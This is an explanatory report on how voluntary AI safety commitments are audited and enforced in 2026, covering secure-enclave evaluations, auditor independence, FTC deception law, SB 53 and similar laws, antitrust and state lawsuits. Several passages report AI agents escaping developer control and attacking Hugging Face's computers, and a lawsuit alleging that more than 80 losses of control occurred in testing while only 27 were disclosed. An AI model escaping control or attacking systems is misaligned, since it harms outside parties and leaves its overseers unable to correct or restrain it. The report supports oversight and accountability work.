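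Another way to protect secrets is a double-blind evaluation, which AVERI used in summer 2026 to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Google wanted to keep the model's weights private, and AVERI wanted to hide the test questions from Google because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen. Both sides approved the code in advance and sent encrypted material to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator should not be able to read. The enclave ran the test, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

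MINT Research describes some weaknesses in the trial. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. The model fitted on a single chip, while the most capable models need many. The computing cost was small, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work.

The method also can check only some promises. It can show how a model answers dangerous questions without exposing the questions or the weights, but not whether a company gave its safety team the promised resources or ignored a warning from its staff. To check those promises, somebody still has to read internal records and talk to people.

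### What the accord's auditors would need

Anthropic describes the accord's pledge on outside checks, due by 31 December 2026, as covering "auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks a company's conduct against a standard, while an evaluator may only study a model and report the findings. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord.

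To count as independent, an auditor would need protection from losing its income or access after a bad report. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested that the industry could pool its funding, or that "auditees can pay but not select". Under the second rule, companies would pay and an outside body would assign the auditors, much as in Gujarat. That body should probably not be the White House task force alone, since the government has been fighting Anthropic in court. Donations can also replace fees for a while. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but donors may not want to pay for routine audits of six rich companies every year.

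A fixed term would stop a company from dismissing an auditor during an awkward investigation. The auditor would also need the power to choose which records and staff to examine, and to publish any refusal, as Transluce can. The company could redact sensitive evidence, but not the verdict on whether it had kept each of the accord's promises. A deadline for redactions would prevent the company from delaying a bad verdict indefinitely.

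Each auditor checks a company against minimum standards that the company writes itself and need not finish until a month after it hires the auditor. An auditor limited to checking compliance could honestly pass a company with very weak standards, so the auditor should also be free to criticise the standards. A second auditor could repeat a random sample of the checks, at least for questions with clear answers.

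If each company published its auditor's contract as soon as it was signed, outsiders could judge much of the auditor's independence before any audit was complete. They could see from the fee, the grounds for dismissal and the redaction rules how free the auditor was to report a broken promise.

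## How law enforces and limits voluntary commitments

Breaking a voluntary commitment such as the September accord carries no legal penalty of its own. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that existing security laws would punish careless companies, but safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

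A promise can acquire legal force. A company that uses one to mislead people may break the laws against deception. Some statutes now require developers to follow the safety policies they publish. A company may also sign a binding agreement to get something it needs from officials. Each of these adds to F, the legal penalty in the keeping condition.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive American consumers. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, it has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers behaving reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

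Much of American privacy enforcement grew out of the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against deceptive business practices. Few companies had to publish a privacy policy in the 1990s, but if a company chose to publish one, the FTC could treat a false statement in it as deception. The FTC later accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled, and a 2012 order barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required regular outside assessments for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle allegations that it had broken that order.

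Facebook paid no fine for the original deception. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule. A developer with no such order against it is therefore more likely to face years of supervision than a large immediate penalty.

Some lawyers expected the FTC to police AI promises too. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) took that view four days after the first White House commitments. Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, added that the promised tests and reports would produce documents the FTC could use as evidence. How far the FTC can police a promise depends on the kind of statement the company makes. The examples below are invented.

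| Statement | When it would probably be deceptive |
|---|---|
| "An outside auditor reviewed this model" | If no auditor did |
| "We monitor our test systems at all times" | If the monitoring had serious gaps |
| "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" | If the company never meant to, or let customers go on believing it after dropping the plan |
| "We aim to lead the industry in safety" | Almost never |

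Deception law can penalize a company that never meant to keep its promise. It is harder to apply to time inconsistency, where a company means its promise but later finds it too expensive to keep, because breaking a sincere promise does not make it a lie. Courts also tend to excuse companies that fall short of vague ideals. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the ethics code that the company had promoted, and in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the claim because it considered the code "inherently aspirational". That was a securities case, but an AI company could make the same argument about a promise of "robust" security.

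Deception law also leaves a gap because it requires showing that a statement was material. A false claim about biological weapons tests might not affect what a law firm buys, so the law can fail to protect outsiders for much the same reason that customers do.

The FTC would have its strongest case under the 2026 accord if a company falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor. A company that openly missed the deadline would be much harder to accuse of deception. The same is true of a company whose board committee never met, because the companies promised only to "aim to" hold that review. The FTC would also have to choose to bring the case, and the president who negotiated the accord appoints its commissioners. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and do not answer to the president.

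Deception law may discourage some safety measures. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which a company may be deceiving users if it intentionally steers an AI system's answers away from what they reasonably expect, according to the law firm Steptoe. The FTC's examples include changes made in response to public pressure, according to Inside Privacy. A developer that kept a promise to reduce bias could therefore face a federal complaint if it did not adequately disclose the change. The simplest defence would be to tell users about it. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, warns that companies may find it hard to reconcile the proposal with state law and their own commitments on responsible AI.

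### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets the state enforce large developers' safety commitments without showing that any customer was misled. Since 1 January 2026, it has required these developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

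SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how developers manage it. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

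*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law under which government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but has the means to check them. A company's duty is therefore only as demanding as the safety framework it writes. The company can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it first.

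New York and the European Union have taken related approaches.

| Law | Main duties | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models and critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
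| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In Europe, a developer can show that it meets its duties under the AI Act by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply to every developer that offers such models in the EU. A company that leaves the code must show in some other way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, put it into practice and report to the EU's AI Office.

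*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. It also finds that the stricter state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled existing industry practice passed. Voluntary frameworks thus helped determine how much lawmakers required of companies.

In 2026, Illinois enacted a frontier AI safety law that goes further than those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that, unlike the other two, the Illinois law requires independent audits. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process for staff. The three laws are otherwise similar, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their enforcement provisions as nearly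 identical.

### The first alleged breach

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

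The group replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was embarrassing because the law requires only that a company follow whatever plan it chooses and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce a case against OpenAI at the time.

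The dispute shows why companies can still benefit from vague drafting under a law like this. A company that writes an ambiguous framework can choose the interpretation that suits it when a release is due, and the state then has to persuade a court that the other interpretation was right.

SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One type of critical safety incident in the law is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025), but the agents attacked computers and did not physically hurt anyone. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the attack.

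### Is $1 million enough?

During the same negotiations, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than an average day's revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

A larger company has more to gain from skipping a promised test. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year expects a new model to raise that by 5%, and can release it four weeks early by breaking its framework. The early release would bring in about $38 million. If running the model cost half of that, G would be about $19 million. A $1 million penalty would offset little of that gain, even if the state were certain to find out.

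California could seek a penalty for each violation, but the law does not specify whether every day or every skipped test counts separately. Canceling the gain would take about 20 violations at the maximum penalty. Under the EU's rules, the same company could face a fine of up to $300 million. Even a one in ten chance of paying that fine would outweigh the $19 million, although regulators often impose less than the maximum.

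Even a small fine can have wider effects. A court ruling that a developer broke its own safety policy would be far clearer than most accusations against AI companies, and customers, investors and legislators might react to it. If they did, SB 53 would deter companies mainly by raising q, R and T.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

OpenAI made some of its most binding promises because it needed the approval of two state officials. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, still controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. In October 2025, both agreed not to object in return for written commitments.

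Under these terms, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, which will receive Transluce's unredacted report, can require safeguards and halt the release of a model.

Officials could withhold something valuable until OpenAI agreed, leverage the White House lacked when it asked for the accord. Their side also still includes a party to the agreement who can sue. But they gave up much of their leverage once the restructuring went ahead, and the committee that can halt a release consists of OpenAI's own directors. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked California to revisit the deal in May 2026. The coalition argued that evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam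 Altman showed OpenAI abandoning its charitable mission.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the Hugging Face attack that September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, notes that Bonta had signed the binding agreement a year earlier.

### The lawsuits of 2026

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies. These claims rest on OpenAI's statements, most of which concern what it said it was already doing, so they avoid the difficulty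 with promises about the future.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap supports the state's case but does not prove deception, since OpenAI may not have claimed that its public list was complete. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

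The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

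The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI defendants would owe at most $400,000 in total. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted one for each customer, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of many thousands of communications. The old consumer law could therefore cost an AI company much more than the state's new AI law, though it is harder to show that customers relied on statements about laboratory tests than on advertisements.

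The suits by other states mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. Eight states sued in October over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, and they also allege that OpenAI presented the chatbot as safer than it was. Florida had sued in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's claims include negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026), and of these only misrepresentation depends on what OpenAI told people. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could deter an executive who would treat a fine on the company as a business expense.

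### Whether legal risk makes companies promise less

A heavier penalty makes a promise more believable but can also stop a sincere company from making it. Suppose a promise would earn a company trust worth 5, and there is a 10% chance that an emergency will force the company to break it. If the penalty is 20, the expected legal cost is 2 and the company makes the promise, but if the penalty is 100, the expected cost is 10, which is more than the trust is worth, so the company doesn't make it.

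Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This is consistent with concern about liability, because separate documents let a company keep its more ambitious aims out of the one that the state enforces.

But legal risk does not explain well why, two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. By then the promise was not part of the compliance framework, so breaking it would not clearly have triggered SB 53's penalty for violating that framework. Anthropic cited competition and the difficulty of judging its models. However, a company that feared lawsuits might not admit it, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could also apply to a voluntary policy.

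The law also made Anthropic address risks that its voluntary policy no longer covered. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy removed nuclear and radiological risks, along with references to cyber operations. All the state laws cover nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks, so Anthropic must still address them in its compliance framework. A statute that specifies which subjects companies must cover can prevent them from avoiding liability through silence. SB 53 specifies the subjects but leaves companies free to promise little about each one.

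### When rivals agree to slow down

Companies that jointly promise restraint may break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay new models could be treated as an agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

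The courts' suspicion has some basis. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. A pact between AI developers could likewise protect the slowest of them from a rival with better safeguards.

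Some joint promises carry more legal risk than others. Companies can generally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, and agreeing on how to test a model is usually less risky than agreeing on when to release it. A company can also announce on its own what it would do if others held back, as Anthropic has, but a court might treat a series of coordinated announcements as evidence of an agreement.

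A president's approval does not by itself protect companies from antitrust claims. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a scheme did not give the companies immunity. Congress could pass an exemption for AI safety. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow certain voluntary agreements that the government has formally approved and supervises. Officials used it for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover a pause in AI training.

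### Pressure without a law

Companies can voluntarily promise disclosures that a law might not be able to require. Nonnecke notes that a federal appeals court struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about political advertisements, because it violated the platforms' right to free speech. A law forcing AI companies to disclose data and models could face a similar challenge, but voluntary disclosure would not.

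Officials can abuse voluntary commitments by using them to avoid the legal checks on rulemaking. When an agency makes a rule, it normally has to invite public comment and explain its reasoning, and companies can challenge the rule in court. If an official instead privately threatens a company into making a promise, there may be no rule to challenge, and the public may never learn what the company gave up or received.

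In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court limited such pressure. The gun rights group accused Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, of pressing them to stop doing business with it and offering to overlook unrelated violations if they did. The court unanimously held that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade companies but may not use their power over them to punish or suppress views the officials dislike. In 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the group's claim for damages.

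The ruling applies most clearly to promises about what an AI model may say. It would probably not stop an official from asking for better computer security, or from warning that Congress may legislate if companies do nothing. An official who threatened an unrelated investigation unless a developer changed its chatbot's political answers would face much greater legal risk. The conflicting rulings on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic show how hard it can be to distinguish retaliation for speech from a dispute over contract terms.

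Officials are less vulnerable to legal challenge when they threaten regulation openly and limit the threat to the conduct they want to change. A company that signs a commitment because it fears losing an unrelated contract or export licence may have grounds to ask a court to stop the pressure.
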